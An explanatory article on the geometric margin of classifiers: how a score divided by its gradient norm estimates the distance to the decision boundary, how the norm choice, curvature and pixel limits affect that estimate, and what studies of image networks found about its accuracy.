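# The geometric margin of a classifier as a measure of robustness

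## What is the geometric margin, and why is the score divided by the gradient norm?

The geometric margin of a classifier estimates how far an input is from the nearest input that would get a different prediction. A classifier assigns each input, such as an image, to one of a fixed set of classes, usually by computing a numerical score. The geometric margin is this score, taken as positive if the prediction is correct and negative if it is wrong, divided by the norm (length) of the score's gradient at that input.

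The ratio is an exact distance for a linear score but an approximation for a neural network. Its main advantage for networks is that it takes little computation. One evaluation of the network gives the score, and one pass of backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing derivatives in a network, gives the gradient. In *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) describe the exact distance as computationally intractable for deep models.

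Researchers study this distance mostly because of robustness. A standard neural network may classify an image correctly and then misclassify a copy that looks identical to a person. If the nearest input with a different prediction is far from the image, small changes to the image cannot cause this error. The distance is therefore a natural measure of robustness at a single input, and the geometric margin is the simplest way to estimate it.

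### Scores, boundaries and perturbations

A binary classifier assigns each input $x$, a list of numbers, to one of two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Its *score function* $f$ maps $x$ to a real number, and the classifier predicts the sign of that number. The *decision boundary* is the set of inputs where $f(x) = 0$. When $f$ is continuous, any path from an input with a positive score to one with a negative score crosses this boundary.

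An *adversarial perturbation* is a change to an input, usually small, that someone chooses so that the prediction changes. The *boundary distance* is the distance from $x$ to the nearest point of the decision boundary:

$$\min_r \|r\| \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x + r) = 0.$$

This equals the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation. (Strictly, the perturbation has to go a hair past the boundary, which makes no practical difference.)

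In one dimension, the boundary can be a single threshold. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) studies such a case, with training inputs at −1 and +1. A threshold at 0.4 classifies both inputs correctly, but the input at +1 is only 0.6 away from a change of prediction, while the input at −1 is 1.4 away. The best threshold is 0, where both distances are 1.

The *score margin* is $y f(x)$, where $y$ is the correct label. It is positive when the prediction is correct and negative when it is wrong. The score has to reach zero before the prediction changes, but a large score margin is not by itself a sign of safety, because the score has no fixed scale. Replacing $f$ with $2f$ doubles every score but leaves its sign the same at every input, so the boundary does not move. Ng and Ma (2019) note in *CS229 Lecture Notes* that scaling up the parameters of a linear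 classifier can make the score margin as large as one likes without changing anything meaningful.

Rescaling a neural network's weights can also change its score without changing its predictions, and the effect compounds with depth. For example, suppose a three-layer network has no bias terms, and its units replace negative values with zero and leave positive values unchanged. Doubling all the weights multiplies the final score by eight, because each layer's output doubles relative to its input.

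Fixing the scale does not solve the problem, because a score can also be flat near the boundary. *Kernel of Partition Paths* (2026) contains an extreme example on the interval from 0 to 1, where the boundary is at 1/2 and the size of the score is $e^{-1/|x - 1/2|}$. At $x = 0.6$ the score is about 0.000045, although the boundary is 0.1 away. If inputs are uniform on the interval, roughly 14% of them have a score smaller than one millionth. Someone who read these scores as distances would conclude that a large part of the data was almost on the boundary.

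The opposite error, a large score close to the boundary, matters more for robustness. Many training losses reward a gap between the score of the correct class and the scores of the others. *Controlling Neural Level Sets* (2019) points out that such a loss does not penalize a small distance in input space as long as the scores on the training data are correct. A steep score function can therefore achieve a low loss even when the boundary is very close to the data.

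The distance from an input $x$ to the decision boundary depends on both the score and how fast the score changes as the input moves. The *gradient* $\nabla f(x)$ is the vector of the score's partial derivatives with respect to the input's coordinates (not the network's weights, as in training). Its Euclidean length is the fastest rate at which the score changes as the input moves away from $x$. If the score is 20 and can fall by at most 5 per unit of movement, the input must move at least 4 units for the score to reach zero. Doubling $f$ doubles both the score and the rate, so the quotient is still 4. Dividing a score by a rate in score per unit of input also gives a quantity in units of input, as a distance should be.

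### The exact distance for a linear score

For a linear score, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, this reasoning is exact. The boundary is a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. For any two points $u$ and $v$ on the boundary, $w \cdot u + b = w \cdot v + b = 0$, so $w \cdot (u - v) = 0$. Therefore $w$ is perpendicular to every direction within the boundary, and the shortest path from $x$ to the boundary is parallel to $w$.

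Ng and Ma turn this into a formula. Suppose $x$ is on the positive side at distance $t$. Since $w/\|w\|_2$ has length one, the nearest boundary point is $x - t\,w/\|w\|_2$. That point has score zero:

$$w \cdot x - t\,\frac{w \cdot w}{\|w\|_2} + b = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = \frac{w \cdot x + b}{\|w\|_2}.$$

The gradient of a linear score is $w$ at every input, so this is the score divided by the norm of its gradient.

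For $w = (3, 4)$, $b = -5$ and $x = (3, 4)$, the score is $9 + 16 - 5 = 20$ and the length of $w$ is $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$, so the distance to the boundary is $20/5 = 4$. The nearest boundary point is $(0.6, 0.8)$, where the score is $1.8 + 3.2 - 5 = 0$. Replacing $f$ with $2f$ doubles the score to 40 and the gradient to $(6, 8)$, which has length 10, so the distance is still 4.

### Other norms and the dual norm

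So far, distance has meant straight-line distance, the $\ell_2$ norm. Work on adversarial perturbations often uses two other norms. The $\ell_\infty$ norm of a perturbation is the largest absolute change to any single coordinate, which suits an attacker who may alter every pixel a little. The $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and it favours perturbations that alter a few coordinates a lot.

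The numerator of the formula is the same for each of them, but the denominator differs because the fastest way to lower the score depends on how the size of the attacker's change is measured. In the example, the score has to fall by 20. An attacker who may change each coordinate by up to $t$ should lower both, which lowers the score by $3t + 4t = 7t$, and so needs $t = 20/7$. An attacker whose changes may add up to at most $t$ should lower only the second coordinate, where each unit lowers the score by 4, and so needs $t = 5$.

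| Norm of the perturbation | Norm of the gradient (3, 4) | Boundary distance | Nearest boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | $\ell_2$, which is 5 | 4 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_1$, which is 7 | 20/7, about 2.86 | (1/7, 8/7) |
| $\ell_1$ | $\ell_\infty$, which is 4 | 5 | (3, −1) |

The norm in the second column is the *dual norm* of the one in the first. In general, the dual norm of $w$ is the largest value of $w \cdot r$ over all perturbations $r$ of size at most one, so it is the fastest rate of change available to an attacker with that kind of budget. For the $\ell_p$ norms, Hölder's inequality identifies it:

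$$|w \cdot r| \le \|w\|_q \, \|r\|_p \qquad \text{where} \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1.$$

A perturbation that reaches the boundary must satisfy $w \cdot r = -f(x)$. Hölder's inequality then gives $|f(x)| \le \|w\|_q \|r\|_p$, so $\|r\|_p \ge |f(x)| / \|w\|_q$. No smaller perturbation can reach the boundary, but some perturbation of that size does, since for every $w$ there is an $r$ that makes Hölder's inequality an equality. For $\ell_2$, this $r$ is parallel to $w$. For $\ell_\infty$, it changes every coordinate by the same amount, each in the direction that moves the score toward zero. For $\ell_1$, it changes only the coordinate with the largest absolute weight. The distance to the boundary is therefore $|f(x)| / \|w\|_q$, and using the wrong norm in the denominator gives the wrong distance even for a linear classifier.

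In high dimensions, the choice of norm changes the margin a great deal. Suppose an image has 256 pixels and the gradient has the same size $c$ at each of them. Its $\ell_2$ norm is $16c$ and its $\ell_1$ norm is $256c$, so the $\ell_\infty$ distance is one sixteenth of the $\ell_2$ distance. Both distances describe the same classifier at the same image, so a margin is hard to interpret unless the norm is stated.

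### From a linear score to a neural network

The boundary of a neural network is generally curved or made of many flat pieces, and the problem of finding its nearest point has no closed-form solution. The way around this is to replace the score function near $x$ by its first-order Taylor expansion, the linear function with the same value and the same gradient at $x$:

$$f(x + r) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x) \cdot r.$$

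Setting the right-hand side to zero gives the linear problem again, with $\nabla f(x)$ in the place of $w$. The smallest solution has size $|f(x)| / \|\nabla f(x)\|_q$. Jolicoeur-Martineau and Mitliagkas (2019), in *Gradient Penalty from a Maximum Margin Perspective*, go through this derivation, then replace the absolute value $|f(x)|$ by the score margin $y f(x)$. The result is the *geometric margin*:

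$$\frac{y f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_q}.$$

The formula is defined only at inputs where the gradient is nonzero, which are called *regular points*. Inputs where the gradient is zero are called *critical points*.

The approximation enters at exactly one place, the terms that the Taylor expansion leaves out. A proof in *Neural Expansion* (2026) keeps them and looks at one direction at a time. In the two-class case, suppose that a step of length $t$ from $x$ in the direction $d$ ends on the boundary, and let $R$ be the difference between the true score there and the linear prediction. Then

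$$t = \frac{f(x) + R}{-\nabla f(x) \cdot d},$$

with no approximation at all. If $x$ is on the positive side and $d$ is the direction of steepest descent, the denominator is the $\ell_2$ norm of the gradient, and dropping $R$ leaves the geometric margin. So the ratio is trustworthy to the extent that $R$ is small compared with the score. But $R$ depends on how the function behaves between $x$ and the boundary, and the score and gradient at $x$ carry no information about that.

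The flat score from *Kernel of Partition Paths* is a useful test because its geometric margin is easy to work out by hand. At distance $s$ from the boundary, the slope is the score divided by $s^2$, so the geometric margin is $s^2$. At $x = 0.6$, the geometric margin is 0.01, but the true distance is 0.1. Multiplying the score by a million would leave the margin unchanged, because dividing by the gradient norm removes the arbitrary scale. It doesn't remove the error due to curvature, which makes the margin ten times too small here.

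### Misclassified inputs

The factor $y$ makes the geometric margin negative when the prediction is wrong. Suppose the input in the linear example has the label −1. Its score is still 20, so the classifier predicts +1, and the geometric margin is −4. An attacker who wants a wrong prediction doesn't need to change this input. The absolute value of the margin is still the distance to the boundary, but it is now how far the input would have to move for the prediction to become correct.

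Keeping the sign puts correctly and incorrectly classified inputs on one scale. Elsayed and colleagues use the signed distance in a training loss that penalizes any input lying less than a target distance inside the region of its own class. With a target of 1, a correctly classified input at distance 0.4 from the boundary falls short by 0.6. A misclassified input at the same distance falls short by 1.4, because it must move 0.4 to reach the boundary and another 1 beyond it. Without the sign, the loss would be the same for both inputs.

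The correct label is unknown at deployment, so people usually use the absolute value of the ratio instead. This measures how stable the prediction is but doesn't show whether the prediction is right.

### Several classes

A classifier with $n$ classes computes $n$ scores, $f_1(x)$ to $f_n(x)$, and predicts the class with the highest one. Each rival class $j$ then gives a two-class problem of its own. Its score function is the difference $f_y - f_j$, where $y$ now stands for the correct class, and its boundary is the set of inputs where the two scores tie. The geometric margin is the smallest of the ratios:

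$$\min_{j \neq y} \frac{f_y(x) - f_j(x)}{\|\nabla f_y(x) - \nabla f_j(x)\|_q}.$$

When all the scores are linear and the prediction is correct, the geometric margin is the exact distance from the input to the decision boundary. *DeepFool* (2015), a paper about an attack based on this linear geometry, describes the region where one class has the highest score as a polyhedron with at most one face for each rival class. The smallest perturbation that changes the prediction projects the input onto the closest face.

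Two classes can tie at an input where a third class beats both, and such a tie doesn't affect the prediction. Taking the minimum also rules out these ties, because the predicted class beats every rival at all inputs closer to $x$ than its nearest tie with any of them. By continuity, no rival can beat it at that tie.

The nearest decision boundary may not be the one with the second-highest-scoring class. Suppose the correct class has a score of 5, the runner-up has 4 and a third class has 2. The gap to the runner-up is 1, and if the gradient of that gap has norm 2, the estimated distance to the runner-up's boundary is 0.5. The gap to the third class is 3, but if its gradient has norm 10, the estimated distance is only 0.3. As with two classes, a score gap doesn't measure distance until it is divided by its gradient norm.

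This takes more computation, since each rival needs its own gradient. Elsayed and colleagues used all nine rivals on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two image datasets with ten classes. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, they used only the highest-scoring rival, and found that adding more increased the computation without improving performance. This shortcut is reasonable in training but riskier for measuring robustness, because leaving out a rival can only make the margin look larger. In the example above, the shortcut would give 0.5, while the full formula gives 0.3.

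The denominator contains the norm of the difference between the two gradients, and their separate norms cannot replace it. If moving the input raises both scores at nearly the same rate, the gap between them hardly changes. With gradients of $(10, 0)$ and $(9, 0)$ and a score gap of 1, the estimated distance is 1, even though both scores change quickly. Adding the two norms instead would give 1/19.

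For a misclassified input, the minimum is negative, and its size means something slightly different than in the two-class case. To be classified correctly, the input has to move until the correct class outscores every class that currently beats it. With linear scores, the size of the minimum is the distance to the farthest of the boundaries between the correct class and each of those classes, but crossing all of them may take a longer move.

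### Where the formula came from

The ratio predates its use in neural networks, and it also arose outside classification, in fitting an ellipse to points in an image. The ellipse is the set of points where some polynomial $G(x, y)$ is zero. The natural measure of fit is the distance from each data point to the ellipse, but that distance is awkward to compute. The value of $G$ is an easier substitute. Turner in 1974 and Sampson in 1982 independently proposed dividing that value by the norm of the gradient of $G$, and computer vision researchers still call the result the Sampson error or Sampson distance.

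Agin (1981), in *Fitting Ellipses and General Second-Order Curves*, explains why the division is necessary. A common method fixed the scale of $G$ by setting its constant term to 1. At the origin $G$ is then always 1, so a curve that passes close to the origin needs large coefficients for $G$ to fall from 1 to 0 over a short distance. These coefficients also make $G$ large at the data points, so a method that minimizes those values will push the curve away from the origin for no geometric reason. Agin shows a fitted curve that clearly misses the data near the origin. Agin proposes two remedies, one of which is to divide the value of $G$ at each point by the size of its gradient there, as a reasonable approximation to the perpendicular distance. Gabriel Taubin later extended the approximation to more general curves and surfaces and studied its accuracy.

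The distance to a hyperplane became central to classification through the support vector machine, which picks the hyperplane that separates two classes with the widest gap. Cortes and Vapnik, in *Support-Vector Networks* (1995), trace this optimal hyperplane to work from 1965. They fix the scale by requiring a score margin of at least 1 on every training input. The gap between the classes is then $2/\|w\|_2$, so the shortest $w$ gives the widest gap. Since the gradient of a linear score is its weight vector $w$, the support vector machine already controls the gradient norm.

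Support vector machines usually map the inputs into a space of many more dimensions and separate the classes there. The gap between the classes is a distance in that space, so it does not directly measure robustness in pixel space, which is how far an image has to move to reach the decision boundary. Estimating that distance requires the gradient of the score with respect to the original input.

The dual norm came later. Mangasarian (1997), in *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane*, built a separation method on a closed formula for projecting a point onto a plane in any norm. Others had derived the formula in different settings, but according to Audet, Hansen and colleagues (2004), in *Exact Solution of L∞-norm and L2-norm Plane Separation*, Mangasarian appears to have been the first to use it explicitly for linear classification. Audet and colleagues also describe how to fix the free scale of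 $w$ by requiring its dual norm to equal 1. This makes the denominator 1 and rules out the useless solution $w = 0$, which had troubled some earlier methods.

Work on neural networks reintroduced the Taylor step, and several groups arrived at it within a few years. Elsayed and colleagues credit Huang and colleagues with independently deriving the formula in 2015, and note similar linearizations in 2017 papers by Matyasko and Chau and by Hein and Andriushchenko. Most of this work was about resisting adversarial perturbations. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) instead used the signed ratio to predict how well a trained network will do on new data.

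### Two meanings of "geometric margin"

Authors use the name "geometric margin" for two quantities. Jolicoeur-Martineau and Mitliagkas use it for the ratio and call the true distance simply the margin. *Kernel of Partition Paths* uses it for a true distance to the set where the score is zero. Ng and Ma deal with linear classifiers, where the two quantities are equal. For a neural network they can differ by a large factor, as the flat score showed. Here "geometric margin" always means the ratio, and "boundary distance" means the true distance.

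The word "margin" on its own is used even more loosely. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) criticizes the literature for using it interchangeably for differences between output scores, distances in input space and distances in a network's hidden layers. The score margin has the older name "functional margin", and some authors call it the output margin. The boundary distance is also called the input margin or the robustness margin. A margin can describe a single input or a whole dataset, and a dataset's margin is normally the smallest margin of any input in it. The gap $2/\|w\|_2$ of a support vector machine, also called a margin, spans both sides of the boundary, so it is twice the distance from the boundary to the nearest training input.

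## When does the geometric margin equal the true distance, and how wrong can it be?

The geometric margin equals the distance to the boundary if the score falls at a constant rate along the steepest direction until it reaches zero, and no other direction reaches zero in a shorter distance. Linear scores always meet this condition, but trained networks rarely meet it exactly. The error depends on how much the gradient changes between the input and the boundary, so a bound on that change limits how far the margin can be above or below the true distance. Measurements on image classifiers mostly suggest that the margin underestimates the distance. In one small network, the true distance was at least 20 times the margin for some inputs.

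### Exact cases

As the previous section showed, the margin is exact for a linear score $w \cdot x + b$. It is also exact for a signed distance function, whose absolute value is the distance to the boundary and whose gradient has length one. Some networks are designed to approximate such functions.

Another exact case covers networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative values with zero. Such a network splits the input space into regions with flat walls. Within a region, no unit switches between zero and positive output, so the network is an affine function of its input, with a different function in each region. The decision boundary inside each region is a piece of a hyperplane, and the pieces join at the walls. *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) computes these regions exactly on two-dimensional slices of the input space.

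*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) shows that the margin is exact for such a network if it is no larger than the distance from the input to the nearest wall of the input's region. Inside the region the network equals an affine classifier, so no boundary point there is closer than the margin. The nearest boundary point of that affine classifier lies within the region, so it is also a boundary point of the network. Any boundary point outside the region is at least as far away as the nearest wall, so it cannot be closer than the margin.

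We can check the condition with the same formula. On each wall, the input to one hidden unit is zero. Inside the region that input is an affine function of $x$, so the distance to the wall is the input's absolute value divided by the dual norm of its gradient.

Suppose the condition fails because the score has a kink. For example, the score could be $f(x) = 3 - x$ up to $x = 1$ and fall four times as fast after that, reaching zero at $x = 1.5$.

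- At $x = 0$ the margin is 3, but the boundary is only 1.5 away. The kink is at distance 1, so the condition fails.
- At $x = 1.3$ the score is 0.8 and the slope is −4, so the margin is 0.2. The kink is 0.3 away, the condition holds, and the margin is exact.
- At $x = 1.2$ the margin is 0.3, which is also exact, although the kink is only 0.2 away. The condition is sufficient but not necessary.

### Close to the boundary

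When the score is smooth, the margin becomes accurate as the input approaches the boundary. In curve fitting, Gabriel Taubin showed that the ratio of this estimate to the true distance approaches one as the input nears any boundary point where the gradient is nonzero. Intuitively, the gradient has less room to change when the path to the boundary is shorter.

Farther away, the first-order ratio has clear limits. Taubin (1993), in *An Improved Algorithm for Algebraic Curve and Surface Fitting*, compared it with the exact distance and found that it worked well for unconstrained curves and surfaces but only reasonably for bounded ones. Taubin therefore introduced an approximation that also uses higher derivatives. The version of order $m$ is the positive solution $\delta$ of

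$$|f(x)| = c_1 \delta + c_2 \delta^2 + \dots + c_m \delta^m,$$

where $c_1$ is the gradient norm and each later $c_i$ bounds how much the Taylor term of order $i$ can change the score over a unit step. With $m = 1$ this is the geometric margin.

If $f$ is a polynomial of degree at most $m$, the order-$m$ approximation never exceeds the true distance. The Taylor expansion then has no terms beyond order $m$, so a step of length $\delta$ can change the score by at most the right-hand side. A step shorter than the approximation therefore cannot bring the score to zero. For other functions, the omitted terms can make the approximation exceed the true distance, and the first-order ratio can be too large or too small.

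### A two-sided bound from the curvature

A bound on the second derivatives gives limits that hold for any smooth score. Suppose that $f(x)$ is positive (otherwise replace $f$ with $-f$). Let $g$ be the $\ell_2$ norm of the gradient at $x$, and let $r$ now stand for the geometric margin $f(x)/g$. The *Hessian* is the matrix of second derivatives, and its norm is its largest eigenvalue in absolute value. If $H$ bounds this norm over the relevant region, the gradient changes by at most $H$ per unit of distance moved.

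After a step of length $t$ in any direction, the score is at least

$$f(x) - g t - \tfrac{1}{2} H t^2.$$

This is the worst case for the defender, where the step goes straight downhill and the slope steepens as fast as $H$ allows. The boundary cannot be closer than the $t$ at which this expression is zero. Substituting $f(x) = gr$ and solving the quadratic equation gives

$$t = \frac{-g + \sqrt{g^2 + 2Hgr}}{H}.$$

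For an upper limit, take a step in the direction of steepest descent. The score there is at most $f(x) - gt + \tfrac{1}{2}Ht^2$, because the slope can flatten no faster than $H$ allows. If this expression reaches zero, the true score has reached zero by then too. Solving for $t$ again, dividing both results by $r$ and writing $k = Hr/g$ gives

$$\frac{\sqrt{1 + 2k} - 1}{k} \;\le\; \frac{\text{boundary distance}}{r} \;\le\; \frac{1 - \sqrt{1 - 2k}}{k},$$

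where the right-hand inequality needs $k \le 1/2$. The number $k$ is the largest possible change in the gradient over a step of length $r$, as a fraction of the gradient at the start.

| $k$ | Smallest possible distance / margin | Largest possible distance / margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 1.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.954 | 1.056 |
| 0.25 | 0.899 | 1.172 |
| 0.5 | 0.828 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.732 | no limit |
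| 4 | 0.5 | no limit |

For small $k$, the error is at most about $k/2$ in either direction. As an input approaches the boundary, $r$ tends to zero but $g$ does not, so $k$ tends to zero and so does the error, which also proves Taubin's result.

The true distance has no upper limit when $k > 1/2$, because the score may level off before it reaches zero. If the slope starts at $g$ and shrinks at rate $H$, it reaches zero after a distance $g/H$, and by then the score has fallen by only $g^2/(2H)$. When $k$ is exactly 1/2, this fall equals the starting score, so the score just reaches zero. When $k$ is larger, the score may stop falling while it is still positive, and there may be no boundary at all. For example, $f(x) = x^2 + 1$ is positive everywhere, so the prediction never changes. At $x = 1$ the score, the slope and the second derivative are all 2, so $k$ is 1 and the margin is 1, even though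 there is no boundary at any distance.

The lower limit requires the bound $H$ to hold only within distance $r$ of the input, because the limit is never more than $r$. The upper limit requires $H$ to hold along a segment of length at most $2r$. A bound over the whole input space is also valid but usually makes $k$ larger than necessary.

Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, derive both limits for every $\ell_p$ norm. Their $H$ bounds how much the gradient can change, measured in the dual norm, per unit of distance the input moves. It only has to cover changes relative to the gradient at $x$, so it can be smaller than a bound that covers all pairs of inputs. With several classes, they calculate both limits for each rival class, then take the smallest lower limit and the smallest upper limit. A rival with $k$ above 1/2 gives no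 upper limit, so if $k$ is above 1/2 for every rival, there is no upper limit overall.

A valid $H$ is hard to find in practice. Some certifiers calculate one for networks with smooth units, as *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) does by bounding the Hessian's eigenvalues. A ReLU network has no finite $H$ over a region that contains a kink, because the gradient jumps there. *Neural Expansion* instead bounds the error of the linear prediction directly and subtracts that bound from the score margin before dividing, which gives a lower limit on the distance in each direction.

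### The sphere

The score $f(x) = \|x\|_2^2 - 1$ has the unit sphere as its decision boundary and attains both limits. At an input with $\|x\|_2 = \rho$, the gradient $2x$ has norm $2\rho$, and the Hessian norm is 2 everywhere. So the geometric margin has size $|\rho^2 - 1|/(2\rho)$, while the true distance is $|\rho - 1|$.

| Norm of the input | Size of the margin | True distance |
|---|---|---|
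| 0.1 | 4.95 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.106 | 0.1 |
| 1.1 | 0.095 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.95 | 9 |

At radius 2, $k = 2 \times 0.75 / 4 = 0.375$. The upper limit is $(1 - \sqrt{0.25})/0.375 = 4/3$, which equals the true distance divided by the margin, $1/0.75$. As an input moves inward from radius 2, the slope decreases at the full rate $H$ the whole way, so the margin is as far below the true distance as the bound allows.

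At radius 0.5, $k = 2 \times 0.75 / 1 = 1.5$. The lower limit is $(\sqrt{4} - 1)/1.5 = 2/3$, and the true distance divided by the margin, $0.5/0.75$, again equals this limit. The nearest boundary point is outward, and the slope steepens at the full rate all the way to it.

The margin is the same at radius 0.5 and radius 2, though the true distance is twice as large at radius 2. Outside the sphere, $k$ stays below 1/2 and the true distance is never more than twice the margin. Inside, the margin grows without limit as the input approaches the centre, where the gradient is zero and the margin is undefined.

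The score $\|x\|_2 - 1$ has the same boundary, but its margin is exact everywhere except at the centre, because its gradient has length one and the score changes at a constant rate along each radius. Its Hessian is still nonzero because the gradient changes direction when the input moves sideways. For an input at radius 2, the Hessian norm reaches 1 on the way to the boundary, so $k$ is 1 and the bound allows any true distance from 0.732 upward. The two-sided bound can therefore be very loose even when the margin is exact.

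### Convex and concave scores

The sign of the error is predictable when the score is convex or concave. For an input on the positive side, the margin is never more than the true distance if the score is convex, and never less if it is concave.

The proof for the convex case uses the fact that a convex function lies on or above each of its tangent planes. Let $z$ be the nearest boundary point, in whichever $\ell_p$ norm measures the perturbation. Then

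$$0 = f(z) \;\ge\; f(x) + \nabla f(x) \cdot (z - x) \;\ge\; f(x) - \|\nabla f(x)\|_q \, \|z - x\|_p,$$

where the last step is Hölder's inequality. Rearranging gives $\|z - x\|_p \ge f(x)/\|\nabla f(x)\|_q$, so the distance is at least the margin.

A concave score function lies on or below its tangent plane at the input, which gives the linear prediction. Moving from the input by a distance equal to the margin, in the direction that lowers this prediction fastest, brings the prediction to zero. The true score there is zero or negative, so the path must have met the boundary by that point, and the distance to the boundary is at most the margin.

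The two cases swap where $f$ is negative, because $-f$ is concave when $f$ is convex. The sphere's score is convex, so the margin in the table is too small outside the sphere, where the score is positive, and too large inside, where it is negative. The margin of the flat score $e^{-1/s}$ from the previous section, where $s$ is the distance to the boundary, was too small because that score is convex for $s$ below 1/2.

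The score has to be convex or concave only along the straight path in question. A trained network's score is usually neither convex nor concave everywhere. Even if each class score were convex, the difference between two of them need not be.

### What pixel limits change

An image's pixel values must lie in a fixed range, such as 0 to 255, but the nearest point on the decision boundary may have values outside that range. Requiring the perturbed input to be a valid image limits the perturbations an attacker can use, so the true distance can only stay the same or grow. A margin that was a lower bound on the distance is still a lower bound, but one that was exact may now be too small.

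In the earlier linear example, with score $3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5$ and input $(3, 4)$, the nearest boundary point in the $\ell_1$ norm was $(3, -1)$, at distance 5. If coordinates cannot be negative, the attacker can lower the second coordinate only to 0, which reduces the score from 20 to 4. Reaching the boundary then requires lowering the first coordinate by 4/3, so the distance is about 5.33 instead of 5. If both coordinates had to be at least 1, the score could never fall below 2, and no valid input would get the other prediction.

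In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) found that for 7% of their data, a step in the gradient direction left the set of valid images before it crossed the boundary. The nearest boundary points they calculated by numerical search were all valid images, so in their data the limits on valid images affected the gradient step more than they affected the distance to the boundary.

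Rounding is a separate restriction, because an 8-bit image file stores only whole gray levels. Saving the image therefore erases a perturbation that changes every pixel by a tenth of a level. Distances this small occur in large image classifiers, as the measurements below show.

### How curved the boundaries of real networks are

*Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) shows that, in theory, the curvature of a decision boundary can grow exponentially with the number of layers. Trained image classifiers seem to have much flatter boundaries, at least near real images and in most directions.

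Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, define curvature by fitting balls against the boundary from either side. A flat boundary has curvature 0, and a sphere of radius $R$ has curvature $1/R$. They tested flatness indirectly, by restricting the attacker to a random subspace of $m$ out of $d$ dimensions. If the boundary is flat, the smallest successful perturbation should then be about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the boundary distance. On four networks, the average measured perturbation was between 1.00 and 1.10 times this prediction, even for subspaces with only 1% of the dimensions. Two-dimensional slices through the boundaries also looked nearly flat, except where the boundaries with two different rival classes met. However, random directions are a weak test for curvature confined to a few directions.

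Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, looked for such directions. For two networks, they took 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, found a nearby boundary point for each, and calculated the boundary's curvature there in every principal direction. The boundary was nearly flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few, which were largely the same from image to image. Noise confined to those few directions caused many more errors than noise in the remaining ones. Curvature of one sign also outweighed curvature of the other, but it is hard to tell from this paper which way the boundary tends to bend, because the typical average is negative in the text but positive for 94% to 97% of original images in one of the tables.

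As *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) points out, the decision boundaries of ReLU networks consist of flat pieces, so their curvature is everywhere either zero or undefined. The measured values come from comparing gradients a finite distance apart, and they describe the curvature of a smoothed version of the boundary. This smoothed curvature is arguably more useful here, because the margin's error also builds up over a finite distance.

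### How linear the score is on the way to the boundary

The margin can be inaccurate even when the boundary is flat. If the score at distance $s$ from a hyperplane is $s + s^3$, then at $s = 2$ the score is 10 and the slope is 13, so the margin is 0.77 although the true distance is 2. The margin's accuracy depends on how the score changes along the path to the boundary, which several groups have measured more directly.

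Yousefzadeh and O'Leary compared the margin with distances they found by numerical optimization. Their network had 12 layers and smooth units, and it classified CIFAR-10 images as ships or planes using 200 numbers extracted from each image. The margin was too small by about a factor of 2 for inputs within 0.01 of the boundary, and sometimes by a factor of 20 or more for more distant inputs. A factor above 2 is possible only when $k$ exceeds 1/2, so the curvature bound would have given no upper limit for inputs with such a factor.

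Following the gradient direction to the boundary gave a much better estimate of the distance than the margin did. When Yousefzadeh and O'Leary did this, the distance averaged 1.06 times the shortest they could find. They also report large angles between the gradient direction and the direction to the nearest boundary point, and call the gradient direction unreliable for that reason. But a moderate angle adds little distance. If the boundary is flat, a path 20 degrees off the shortest one is only about 6% longer. Most of the margin's error in this network came from assuming that the score keeps falling at its initial rate.

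Larger networks show the same tendency. *How Local Is Local Enough?* (Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak et al., 2026) applies the DeepFool attack to four ImageNet classifiers. The attack's first step is 2% longer than the geometric margin. If the scores were linear, this step would change every prediction, but it changed only 8.5% to 39.4% of them, depending on the network. The median score gap moved by 66% to 94% of the predicted amount. For most images, the boundary is therefore farther away along this direction than the margin indicates, though there may be a closer boundary point in another direction.

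The median size of these first steps was only 0.06 to 0.13 gray levels per pixel (root mean square), but most of them went beyond the range in which the network behaves linearly. Szymkowiak and colleagues set the end of this range at the point where the change in the network's internal representation of the image differs from the linear prediction by more than 10% in size or direction. The median range was at most 0.04 gray levels along DeepFool's step. It was 0.05 to 0.31 gray levels along random directions in the seven trained networks they studied, and smaller than the error from rounding an image to 8 bits in all but one of them.

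Some evidence for ReLU networks is more favourable. *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (2019) tested the estimate on 200 inputs at a time, for networks with between 938 and 6.4 million parameters. The estimate was typically accurate even for the smallest network, and became more accurate as networks grew. But the inputs had only ten dimensions and were chosen because they lay between the decision boundaries of two similar classifiers, so they were probably close to the boundary, where the estimate should be most accurate.

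The direction of movement also matters. *Neural Expansion* measured how far the linear prediction of a small MNIST network kept roughly the right direction. After training, this distance was about three times as long along the directions to which the network was least sensitive as along the most sensitive ones. Szymkowiak and colleagues also found the shortest linear range along the most sensitive direction. This makes the margin less reliable, because an attacker gains most by moving in the sensitive directions.

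Training lengthened the linear range in *Neural Expansion* but shortened it in the ImageNet study, from 13.2 to 0.12 gray levels for one network and from 6.9 to 0.16 for another. These results may not conflict, because the networks differ greatly in size and *Neural Expansion* checked only the direction of the change in the representation, not its magnitude.

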